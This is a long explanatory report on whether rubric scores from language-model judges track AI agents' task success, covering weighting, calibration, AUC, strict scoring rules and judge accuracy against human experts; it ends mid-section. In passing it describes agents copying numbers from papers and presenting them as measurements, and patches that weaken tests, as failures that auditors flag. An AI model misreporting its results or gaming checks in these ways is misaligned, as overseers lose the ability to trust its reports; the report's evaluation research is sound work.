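# Do rubric scores from language-model judges measure task success?

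## What is a rubric score, and what must it do to stand in for task success?

A rubric score is a number that summarizes how fully a piece of work meets a written list of criteria, the rubric. In AI testing, the work often comes from an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A second language model, the judge, reads the record of what the agent did and decides whether it met each criterion. A program then combines those decisions into the score, usually between 0 and 1.

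Developers use rubric scores to compare agents, choose which version to release and find out why an attempt failed. These uses all depend on the score carrying information about whether the agent did the task. Researchers can test whether it does when a task has both a rubric and a definite right answer, and several groups did so in 2026.

### One run, graded twice

Suppose a solvent has turned up in some of the forty wells that supply a town. An agent receives the raw sensor files, a map of the wells and the discharge records of six nearby factories. It must name the factory responsible and say whether the pollution is rising or falling. One attempt by one agent is a run, and its full record (messages, tool calls and final answer) is its trajectory. If the same agent does the same task again from the start, the new attempt is a replicate.

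The people who set the task know that the answer is factory D, rising. A program can compare the agent's answer with theirs and return pass or fail. That label is the run's outcome, and the program is an outcome grader. For other tasks, the outcome grader may be a set of software tests or a database query. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent said.

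The task-setters also write a rubric with ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 3 by importance. On one run the judge returns these criterion verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the files for all forty wells | 1 | met |
| 2. Converts the readings to a single unit | 2 | met |
| 3. Discards readings from faulty sensors | 1 | met |
| 4. Notices that the map swaps the labels of two wells | 3 | not met |
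| 5. Works out which way the groundwater flows | 3 | met |
| 6. Compares the solvent with each factory's discharge records | 3 | met |
| 7. Corrects for the season before judging the trend | 2 | met |
| 8. Tests at least one rival explanation | 2 | not met |
| 9. Reports how uncertain the result is | 1 | met |
| 10. Draws a conclusion that follows from its own analysis | 2 | met |

The agent trusted the map, traced the solvent to the wrong side of town and answered "factory B, rising". By the answer key the run fails. To get the rubric score, multiply each weight by its verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met), add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights:

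score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here that gives 15/20, or 0.75. The agent got three quarters of the credit and the wrong factory.

A real benchmark also uses swapped labels. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialBench-Long, in which agents must recover a biological conclusion from raw tissue measurements. The researchers deliberately swapped data labels in some tasks, and agents consistently missed the swaps. Each task has a fixed answer key and a rubric built around what the researchers call chokepoints, decisions that any sensible approach must get right.

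The formula is common across fields. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, use it to grade software patches without running them, with weights of 1 for nice-to-have items, 2 for important ones and 3 for must-haves. They hide the weights from the judge so that an item's importance cannot influence the verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric* that ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions, uses the same formula under the name "coverage score". Their own version also allows penalties, which reduce the numerator but leave the denominator unchanged. If the well rubric deducted two points for inventing a reading, and the agent had invented one, its score would drop to 13/20. Other rubrics are holistic and give one grade to the whole piece of work instead of scoring it item by item.

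Language models have only recently been used for this kind of marking. Before that, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), evaluators chose between people, who grasp meaning but are expensive, and automatic metrics, which are cheap but rigid. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) credits Fu and colleagues with first using GPT models to evaluate text. It also cites the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a chatbot test on which strong judges matched human preferences over 80% of the time. Judges of that period mostly picked the better of two answers or graded a single answer. Rubrics with a yes or no on each criterion became common later, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in tests of research replication and medical chat, among others. Some newer judges also gather their own evidence. The 80% figure concerns which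 chat answer people preferred, so it is weak evidence that a judge can decide whether a long data analysis reached the right conclusion.

### Why evaluators want a graded score

Many tasks, such as writing a market report, have no outcome grader because nobody can write an answer key for them. For test items whose answers a program cannot verify, *Best Practice* (2026) accepts judges with detailed rubrics. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. Software is easier to check, but Gerek and colleagues note that tests may be missing or may not cover the change, and that someone must build a working environment for each code base before any test can run. Writing a rubric cost them about 25 cents per task at the median, and judging a patch cost about half a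 cent. In other settings, a check exists but running it would do damage. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a live customer-service system, where testing whether a refund works means issuing the refund.

People could do the grading, at a price. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that their best rubric grader did about as well as a small pilot group of human non-experts, for several orders of magnitude less time and money. (Matching non-experts is a modest bar for work that only experts can assess.)

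Even with a good answer key, almost every run may fail. Of the 792 SpatialBench-Long runs that judges scored, 47 passed. The other 745 are all labeled failures, whether the agent went wrong while loading the files or at the last decision. Diks and colleagues considered having a program grade the intermediate steps, but found that spelling them out risked leaking the intended solution to the agent. So they had judges score the trajectories with rubrics, and the average score was above zero for 725 of the 770 runs that all four judges scored. In *scBench-Long*, a sister benchmark on single-cell data (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 125 of 1,068 runs passed, and 1,066 had a rubric score above zero. These counts don't show that the scores are informative, since a judge that gave every agent a point for opening the files would also produce a nonzero score every time.

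Pass or fail is also a coarse way to compare agents on work that must meet several standards. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents that turn design files into websites. A page can compile and still break the client's design rules, so a check that only tests whether pages compile gives the same result to an agent that follows those rules and one that breaks them.

### Four jobs for one number

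An evaluator who uses a rubric score in place of an outcome may want it to do any of four jobs:

- tell passing runs from failing ones
- state a probability of success, so that 0.75 means three chances in four
- rank agents by how often they succeed
- diagnose a failed run, by showing where the work went wrong

A score that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. For Gerek and colleagues, a score of 0.8 means that a patch meets an estimated 80% of the weighted requirements in the rubric. They say explicitly that it is not the patch's probability of passing the tests.

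Take eight runs at the well task, four by agent A and four by agent B. The run graded above is number 5.

| Run | Agent | Rubric score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | pass |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | pass |
| 3 | B | 0.85 | fail |
| 4 | B | 0.80 | fail |
| 5 | B | 0.75 | fail |
| 6 | B | 0.70 | fail |
| 7 | A | 0.55 | fail |
| 8 | A | 0.50 | fail |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks passing runs above failing ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. The two passes and six failures here make twelve pairs, and the passing run scores higher in all of them, so the AUC is 1, the maximum. If runs 2 and 3 swapped scores, one pair would be in the wrong order and the AUC would be 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. On SpatialBench-Long, Diks and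 colleagues measured an AUC of 0.79.

The same eight scores are poorly calibrated as probabilities of passing. Calibration is how closely a score matches the share of runs with that score that pass. The scores average 0.75, which would mean six passes, but only two runs passed, so the base rate (the share of all runs that pass) is 25%. The four runs between 0.70 and 0.85 should have produced about three passes and produced none. A developer who accepts every run at 0.80 or above takes four runs, two of them failures. A cut-off at 0.90 would separate passes from failures without error, but the developer can't know that without seeing the outcomes.

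A score can also be well calibrated without separating the runs that pass from those that fail. If all eight runs get a score of 0.25, the calibration is perfect because a quarter of them pass, but the AUC falls to 0.5 and the score is useless for choosing among them.

Real scores show the same gap. On SpatialBench-Long, only 5.9% of runs passed, but the failing runs had an average rubric score of 45.8%. Even in the top tenth by score, the pass rate was 34.2%. Quinn and colleagues compared two rubrics on WebShop, a simulated shopping site that gives partial credit for a purchase. The rubric they had tuned on past outcomes ordered runs slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.410 with the true result, against 0.370, where 1 would be the identical order), but the generic rubric was better calibrated, with scores closer to the true values. The study used only 160 labelled runs in all and a 7-billion-parameter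 model as judge, so it is better evidence that ordering and calibration can diverge than that either rubric is superior.

Agent A passed two of its four runs and agent B passed none, yet B has the higher average score, 0.775 against 0.725. B's work is consistently almost complete but it never finds the polluter, while A either solves the task or does badly. A company that picked by average score would release B, even though every passing run scored higher than every failing one.

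Rubric scores can also be better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied a judge that rated customer-service conversations for policy compliance and for whether the agent resolved the request. The ratings predicted success on single conversations only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73. But the judge's average ratings put 25 agents in nearly the same order as their true success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Each agent had roughly 150 conversations, enough for many of the judge's scattered errors to cancel, and the agents ranged from weak to strong, which made them easier to rank.

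Diagnosis depends on the individual verdicts being right, which none of these figures measure. If the judge had wrongly credited the agent in run 5 with spotting the swapped labels and wrongly marked it down on the groundwater flow, the score would still be 0.75, because both criteria have weight 3. The AUC and the averages would not change either, but an engineer reading the verdicts would try to fix the wrong skill.

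Two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity, apply to all four jobs. Reliability is how closely a measurement repeats itself under the same conditions. Gerek and colleagues had their judge score 400 patches five times each against unchanged rubrics, and the scores from any two rounds had an average correlation of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Validity is how well a measurement captures what people use it to measure, and high reliability doesn't guarantee it. The four judges on SpatialBench-Long agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between their mean score and passing was only 0.24. Part of that drop occurs because a finely graded score cannot correlate strongly with a label that is "fail" 94% of the time, so the AUC of 0.79 on the same benchmark is a fairer summary. The rest comes from differences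 between what the judges gave credit for and what the answer key required.

Human ratings can also fail to reflect task success. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 customer-service conversations for satisfaction, without telling them the outcomes. The raters agreed well with each other, but 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. A conversation that satisfied the raters was therefore no more likely than average to have given the customer what they came for.

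## Why can an agent meet most of a rubric and still fail the task?

A rubric score is usually an average, so good work on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. In many tasks, though, one important failure is enough to make the whole task fail. The agent in run 5 got the units, the sensors and the groundwater right but then named the wrong factory, so its work didn't help the town. A task like this succeeds only if everything that matters goes right, and the chance of that can be far below the average score.

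### What averaging hides

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its mean score is 0.90, but its chance of meeting all ten in one run is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the task requires all ten, the agent fails about two runs in three. With twenty criteria, the mean stays at 0.90, but the chance of meeting all of them drops to about 0.12. To pass nine runs in ten on the ten-criterion task, the agent would have to meet each criterion about 99% of the time.

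*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions about US law. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available rubric credit, but only 42.9% of the same answers were completely right.

If agents met each criterion independently, the figure would be even lower. The legal rubrics average 9.4 criteria, and 0.854 to the power of 9.4 is about 0.23. Variation in rubric length explains part of the difference, but agents also tend to meet or miss related criteria together. For example, an agent that finds the right statute is more likely to meet each criterion that depends on it.

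Even a weak correlation between criteria has a large effect on how often an agent meets all of them. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and an agent meets each one 99% of the time in half of its runs and 81% of the time in the other half. The mean score is still 0.90, but the all-met rate is 0.51, up from 0.35 for independent criteria, although the correlation between any two criteria is only 0.09. A mean of 0.90 is compatible with any success rate from zero, if every run misses exactly one criterion, to 90%, if every run meets either all ten or none.

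Putting more weight on the final answer brings rubric scores closer to task success. The well rubric has no criterion for naming the right factory; criterion 10 only requires that the conclusion follow from the agent's own analysis. Adding one with weight 3 would lower run 5's score from 0.75 to 15/23, or 0.65. With weight 20, half of the new total, run 5 would score 0.375. At any higher weight, every run that names the right factory scores above 0.5 and every run that names the wrong one scores below it. This works only if the judge has the answer key, which an evaluator of open-ended work often lacks.

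Heavy weights also don't help catch failures caused by less prominent requirements. Each legal rubric gives the central conclusion the top weight of 3. Models missed at least one top-weight criterion on 29.5% of questions, but those misses account for only about 41% of all failures. Many of the other failing answers lacked a specific statute or controlling authority that the rubric weighted at 1 or 2. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the weighting and grouping. Neither change consistently improved results, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more.

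### Rules for combining verdicts

An evaluator can also replace the average with a stricter rule. Here are three runs at the well task under four rules, treating the three criteria with weight 3 as essential and an invented sensor reading as a severe violation:

| Run | Weighted mean | All must pass | Zero if an essential item fails | Zero on a severe flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 5: misses the swapped labels and tests no rival explanation | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
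| Misses only the statement of uncertainty | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Meets all ten criteria but invents a reading | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Evaluators can report several of these measures at once, since they are all calculated from the same verdicts. *FinFIRST* (2026), a set of 123 financial research questions, reports the plain share of criteria met, the weighted share, and a strict pass rate that counts a question as passed only if the agent meets every criterion.

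The all-must-pass rule makes sense when every criterion is necessary. The lawyers who wrote the rubrics for Drozdov and colleagues judged each criterion necessary for a correct answer and the full list sufficient. Rubrics written by a model may not meet that standard. Gerek and colleagues scored 500 reference patches, the accepted solutions to their coding tasks, against rubrics their agent had written. Only 59 (11.8%) met every criterion, so an all-must-pass rule would have rejected the other 441. The rule also compounds a judge's mistakes. If a judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied criterion, a flawless run on a ten-criterion rubric passes only about 60% of the time.

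A gate is less drastic because it applies only to essential items. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking workflows, gives a run on a single-turn task its weighted mean score if it passes every mandatory requirement, and zero otherwise. *CAP* (2026), a test of agents that work across several websites, arranges its criteria in a tree. A failed critical item sets the branch above it to zero and can reduce the total to zero as well. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online medical consultations, the effect of an omission depends on its severity. An agent may still pass if it leaves out an elective referral, but it fails the whole consultation if it leaves out an emergency referral.

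Gates can erase real progress. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, found that a rule like CAP's could give zero to an attempt that had done a meaningful part of the work. It uses a modified formula that keeps critical items important but still gives proportional credit. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) instead caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check, so a run that averages 0.9 but gets 0.4 on a critical check receives 0.4. The right choice depends on what the score is for. Partial credit is misleading if the question is whether a bank transfer went through, but a developer needs it to compare two agents that both fail nearly everything. CAP reports both a partial-completion score and a success rate.

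An agent can also fail because its conduct makes the rest of the evidence untrustworthy. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers. A model auditor read each run's logs and could flag violations, such as copying a number from the paper and presenting it as a measurement. If a run has even one high-severity flag, the scoring code sets its score to zero, even if the auditor gave it a higher score. Fifty-three runs had such a flag.

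### How much a strict rule changes

The effect of a strict scoring rule depends on how each agent fails. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management-consulting tasks to three agents. Former consultants graded each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including data integrity and analytical rigor, and each response also went through about fifteen yes-or-no checks. The relaxed score, out of 100, weights the grades and the checks equally. The strict score is the same, except that a zero on any of the five criteria makes the whole score zero.

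| Agent | Relaxed score | Strict score | Responses with at least one zero, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 61.51 | 61.44 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.15 | 52.56 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.18 | 38.53 | 29 |

The strict rule increased o3's lead over Claude from about 11 points to 23. It barely changed o3's score because o3's 35 zeros fell on only seven responses, each of which got zero on all five criteria and so had almost no credit to lose. Claude's 62 zeros were spread over 29 responses, about two each, and the strict rule removed any credit those responses had earned on other criteria. Across all three agents, the average correlation between the five criteria was about 0.60.

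Under a third rule, the differences nearly disappeared. Asthana and colleagues accepted a response only if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and passed at least 80% of the checks. Acceptance rates were 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for each of the others. People did the grading, so a lenient model judge cannot explain the gap between partial credit and acceptance in this study.

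Requiring a minimum score on every component can make little difference. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, passes a run that scores at least 85% overall with no component below 3. Dropping the component minimum would pass only five more runs, raising the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%, because runs with a high total rarely had a very weak component.

### Credit for steps and credit for results

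The choice of criteria, and not only the rule that combines them, can let a failing agent score well. Some criteria cover steps, such as reading all forty well files, and others cover results, such as naming the right factory. An agent can meet most of the step criteria and still name the wrong factory.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps all hold data about one fictional user. Of the 1,090 criterion verdicts sorted by type, 270 were about opening an app. On one task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 although it never requested the user's ride. It found the fare and arrival time and reached the final "Request" button, but stopped without pressing it.

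When given a text description of each screen, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a mean rubric score of 81% but passed 52% of tasks. If its passing runs scored close to 100%, its failed runs must have averaged about 60%. Human graders who scored 128 Opus runs also found a wide gap, with a mean rubric score of 70% and a pass rate of 35%.

Jang and colleagues also counted the runs that met every criterion. That share was within about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points of the pass rate. The close match shows that the judge was consistent, but leaves open whether its pass labels were valid, and so whether a perfect score means success. The judge gave the pass label and the criterion verdicts in the same reply, and a judge that has just labeled a task complete is likely to mark every criterion as met, whether or not the agent did the work.

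Agents also differ in how much partial credit they earn on tasks they fail. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, the share of sub-criteria met was 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks passed. On failed tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 met about 65% of the sub-criteria and the weaker Kimi K2.6 about 52%.

Some step criteria are poor predictors of success because an agent can satisfy them without solving the problem. Gerek and colleagues included "integrity" criteria, which check that a patch doesn't weaken tests or make unrelated changes. Used alone, these had an AUC of 0.583, close to guessing, while each of the three other groups had an AUC of about 0.76 or 0.77. A patch that changes one harmless line can meet every integrity criterion and leave the bug in place. These criteria still matter to whoever maintains the code, but they don't measure whether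 the fix works.

An agent can get most of the relevant steps right and still fail if success depends on one it gets wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) scored 1,815 coding runs partly on the quality of the process. Passing and failing runs overlapped in the middle of the scale, where agents had followed a reasonable strategy and then succeeded or failed on one localized step. They overlapped even though the score also included a term for the outcome.

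Drozdov and colleagues avoid the problem by grading only the submitted answer, reasoning that different paths can lead to the same answer and similar paths to different ones. This also avoids penalizing an agent for finding a valid route nobody anticipated, but it gives less information about where a failed run went wrong.

RECLAIM keeps partial credit but ties it to the result. Its auditor places each run in the highest band, from 0 to 10, that the evidence supports, rather than adding up points for steps. A run that executed something but got a result far from the target gets 4, one that measured the right quantity but clearly missed the published value gets 6, and only runs at 8 or above count as reproductions. An agent therefore can't raise its score from 6 to 8 by doing more of the easy steps. On the 33 papers whose authors had released code but no trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored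 6 or more on 22 and 8 or more on nine.

### What the score estimates

Gerek and colleagues give the most explicit account of what a weighted average measures. They imagine a complete list of the task's requirements, each weighted as a maintainer who knows the code would weight it. For their coding tasks, the list includes only requirements that a reader can check from the task description and the patch, without running anything. The true value is the weighted share of these requirements that the patch satisfies. Nobody writes the full list, so the rubric is a sample from it and the score is an estimate of the true value.

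The estimate can go wrong in two places. One error comes from the choice of criteria, because a rubric may leave out real requirements or include things the task never demanded. The other comes from the verdicts, when the judge marks a criterion incorrectly:

score = true share + error from the choice of criteria + error from the verdicts

Run 5 can illustrate both. Suppose the judge was wrong about criterion 3, and the agent had left readings from faulty sensors in its data. Correct verdicts would give 14/20, or 0.70. Suppose also that the full list contains two requirements missing from the rubric, naming the right factory and getting the trend right, each with weight 3. The agent got the trend right and the factory wrong, so it met 17/26 of the full list by weight, or about 0.65. Leaving out the two requirements raised the score by about 0.05, and the mistaken verdict raised it by another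 0.05.

Even with both errors corrected, the score would be the share of requirements met, not the chance of success. Gerek and colleagues also say it should not be read as the percentage of the task completed. They limit comparisons of raw scores to patches graded on the same rubric, because another rubric may sample different requirements.

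## How accurate are a judge's verdicts, and what must the judge see?

Even a rubric that lists every requirement gives a wrong score if the judge marks the criteria wrongly. Researchers measure how often that happens by having experts grade the same criteria and comparing the answers. In several studies from 2026, strong judges matched people on roughly nine criteria in ten. Judges can be much less accurate when deciding whether a whole task succeeded, and their accuracy then depends heavily on what they see and what standard they apply.

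### Checking single criteria against experts

Before scoring thirteen models on Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues tested three candidate judges. Three attorneys and the three judges each marked the same 45 answers to 15 of the legal questions, on a total of 341 criteria. The attorneys' majority vote on each criterion served as the correct label.

GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 87.4% of criteria. That sounds high, but the attorneys passed 67.7% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have matched them on 67.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

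kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often GPT-5.4 and the attorneys would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the criteria and the attorneys passed 67.7%, so chance agreement is 0.663 × 0.677 + 0.337 × 0.323, or about 0.558. Kappa is (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or about 0.715. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

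| Judge | Agreement with attorney majority | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all 341 criteria. The attorneys failed only about a third of these, so GPT-5.4's 5.6% means it passed about 17% of the criteria they had failed. It also failed about 10% of those they had passed. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini had a slightly higher kappa, because GPT-5.4's errors in the two directions nearly cancel, which keeps its overall pass rate close to the attorneys'.

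Errors that cancel in the overall pass rate still distort the scores of individual agents. Suppose a judge always makes mistakes at GPT-5.4's rates. An agent that truly meets 90% of its criteria would score about 82%, and one that meets 40% would score about 46%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to about 36 because the stronger agent has more correct work that the judge can wrongly reject, while the weaker one has more failures that it can miss.

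### Is the judge better than an attorney?

Drozdov and colleagues report a human baseline of 83.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.644, and all three judges beat it. They describe this baseline in the text as how often an attorney agrees with the attorneys' majority, but in the notes to their results table as how often two attorneys agree with each other.

The difference matters because an attorney's vote helps to make the majority. On a panel of three, an attorney ends up in the minority only when both colleagues vote the other way. The judge has no vote, so it gets no such help. Suppose that three attorneys and a judge each mark 90% of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently. All four are equally accurate, but the comparisons come out differently:

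| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One attorney with another attorney | 82% |
| The judge with the attorneys' majority | 88% |
| One attorney with a majority that includes that attorney | 91% |

The judge looks better than the attorneys if the baseline is agreement between pairs, and worse if it is agreement with their own majority.

The legal figures fit this pattern well if 83.4% is the agreement between pairs of attorneys. In that case, the attorneys split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria, and each matched the majority about 91.7% of the time, more often than any judge did. If 83.4% is instead their agreement with the majority, the judges did better than the attorneys despite the attorneys' advantage. But then the attorneys must have split on about half of the criteria, which would be a lot for questions chosen because they have objective answers. More likely, the judges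 are about as accurate as one attorney. A fairer test would leave out each attorney in turn and compare both that attorney and the judge with the other two attorneys.

Drozdov and colleagues also checked their benchmark's final verdict, which is whether an answer meets every criterion. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of 45 answers (86.7%). It differed from the majority on about 43 criteria, roughly one per answer, but on only six final verdicts. An answer that misses three required points still fails if the judge wrongly credits one of them. Such errors should change more verdicts as agents improve, because more answers will then be one criterion away from passing or failing. With only 45 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from about 74% to 94%.

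### Longer records and harder criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, RuVerBench, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. It has 2,458 items, each pairing one criterion with either a research report or a coding agent's trajectory. Two groups of people independently labeled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The researchers resolved the disagreements by going back to the evidence. Eighteen models then judged the items.

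The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met with its accuracy on criteria that were not. A judge that always answers "met" therefore gets 50%, however many criteria were met. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of coding runs, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. The human graders averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. (If these are the people whose labels went into the final ones, the comparison favors them, as it does the attorneys.)

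Coding runs are harder to judge partly because they are longer, averaging about 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 7,100 for the research reports. A criterion about tool use may also require the judge to check every tool call in the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on criteria about whether the agent delivered what the user asked for, but 72.1% on criteria about how the agent used its tools. Skill at one kind of judging also does not carry over fully to another. GPT-5.4, the best judge of coding runs, came fifth on research reports.

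One error that Peng and colleagues describe occurred on a short exchange. A user asked an agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent had hidden instructions never to reveal such keys or mention that rule. It refused to paste the key but explained that a rule forbade it. Under the criterion, the judge had to decide whether the agent had kept its hidden instructions out of its reply. The judge answered yes because the agent had refused, although the refusal had no bearing on whether the reply disclosed the instructions.

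These figures apply to well-written criteria. Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria in their sources as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information without a date. A company that writes its own rubrics in a hurry should expect more disagreement.

### When successes are rare

Kappa and balanced accuracy both guard against a judge that gives the commoner answer every time. Another measure that does so is F1, which suits tasks where few runs succeed. Salunkhe and colleagues used it for RECLAIM, the test in which agents try to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. Three people graded the 396 runs that started, one person to each run, without seeing the model auditor's scores. On the question of whether the agent had reproduced the result, the auditor's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82:

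F1 = 2 × (successes both graders found) / (successes the auditor found + successes the people found)

F1 ranges from 0, when the auditor and the people have no successes in common, to 1, when they find exactly the same ones. The auditor found 73 successes. If the people also found 73, an F1 of 0.82 means that they agreed on about 60 successes and that each counted about 13 that the other rejected. They would then agree on 93% of all runs, but mostly because so many were failures. An auditor that rejected every run would agree with the people on 82% of runs and have an F1 of 0.

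If the human grades are correct, an auditor with those figures would be wrong about more than one in six of the successes it reports. Only one person graded each run, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

### Which way judges err

Some judges give too much credit for work that meets a criterion only in part. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agent-ValueBench*, which tests which values an agent's behavior favors when two values conflict. The test doesn't measure task success, but its grading is similar. A judge reads each trajectory and scores it item by item, with 0 for not met, 1 for partly met and 2 for clearly met. Three psychologists also scored 100 of the trajectories. The judge's score matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The most common disagreement was a human score of 1 and a judge score of 2.

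The psychologists had to give the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, which may explain some of the gap if the judge's prompt lacked that rule. But the judge in iOSWorld, the phone-agent test, also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a higher average rubric score than the human graders did, although the two averages may not cover the same runs.

Judges don't always give too much credit. All three judges on Legal Research Bench failed more criteria than the attorneys did, and Claude and Gemini wrongly failed about three times as many as they wrongly passed. A yes-or-no rubric has no grade for a partly met criterion, so the judge must round up or down. The direction depends on the model, the prompt and the criterion's wording, so an evaluator has to measure it for each new combination.

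### What the judge can see

A judge can be careful and still be wrong if the evidence it needs isn't in front of it. The well task from the start of the report needs different evidence for different questions:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the report state how uncertain the result is? | The final report |
| Did the agent read the files for all forty wells? | The log of its tool calls |
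| Did it convert the readings correctly? | The sensor files and the converted data |
| Did it name the right factory? | The answer key |

A judge that reads only the final report can answer the first question, but for the others it has to rely on the agent's claims. For example, it can't check a citation without following the link. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs met every rubric criterion but failed a separate check of their sources, because a web address was invalid or did not lead to the authority the agent claimed.

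Companies often test new customer-service agents by having one language model play the customer and another score the conversation, then release the agent with the best scores. GAUGE, a study by Bodhwani and colleagues, checks whether those scores track success.

The main test used tau2-bench, a simulated airline and online shop where agents change bookings and orders in a database. Bodhwani and colleagues ran 14 models from six companies, most of them at two settings of randomness, which gave 25 agents and about 3,700 conversations. They measured success with the benchmark's own check of whether the agent had made the right changes and told the customer what it needed to. This check uses no model for the airline, while for the shop it mostly compares databases but also has a model score some statements.

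Judges then rated the conversations on a scale from 1 to 7 in two ways:

- **As a supervisor.** The judge saw the whole record, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and rated whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request.
- **As a customer.** The judge saw only the conversation and rated how it felt.

Three people also rated 150 conversations and found 40 satisfying. As the first section described, those 40 were no more likely than average to have succeeded. The raters' scores for clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

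The judge in the customer's role did about as badly as the people. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while the supervisor's had an AUC of 0.73. These figures come from the main set of conversations, 40.2% of which failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations the supervisor rated 5 or higher, and 32.7% among those the customer rated that high. A high rating from the customer therefore carried a little information, but across their whole range the customer's ratings did not separate successes from failures.

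Bodhwani and colleagues also damaged an agent on purpose. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in twelve configurations, four of which had limits so tight that the agent almost never finished a task. The prompt and tools stayed the same throughout. These are the average ratings:

| Configurations | Tasks completed | Judge as supervisor | Judge as customer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working ones | 65% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
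| Four damaged ones | 5% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| One of the four, stopped after six steps | 0% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The agent in the last row never completed a task. It was polite and attentive until the conversation stopped, and both the people and the judge in the customer's role rated it above the average working agent. The supervisor could see that the order in the database had not changed.

The two judging roles differ in the question as well as the evidence. In one, the judge decides whether the agent resolved the request, and in the other, it rates how the conversation felt. To measure the effect of the evidence alone, an evaluator would have to ask the judge the same question with and without the tool calls. The comparison does show that a satisfaction rating cannot be used as a measure of task success, even when it closely matches human satisfaction.

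### Seeing the record is not enough

A judge that sees the tool calls can still miss a serious failure. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on 90 tau2-bench tasks, 24 times each, for 2,160 runs. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each conversation with its tool calls and decided whether the run had passed. Im compared these verdicts with the benchmark's check of the final database and required actions.

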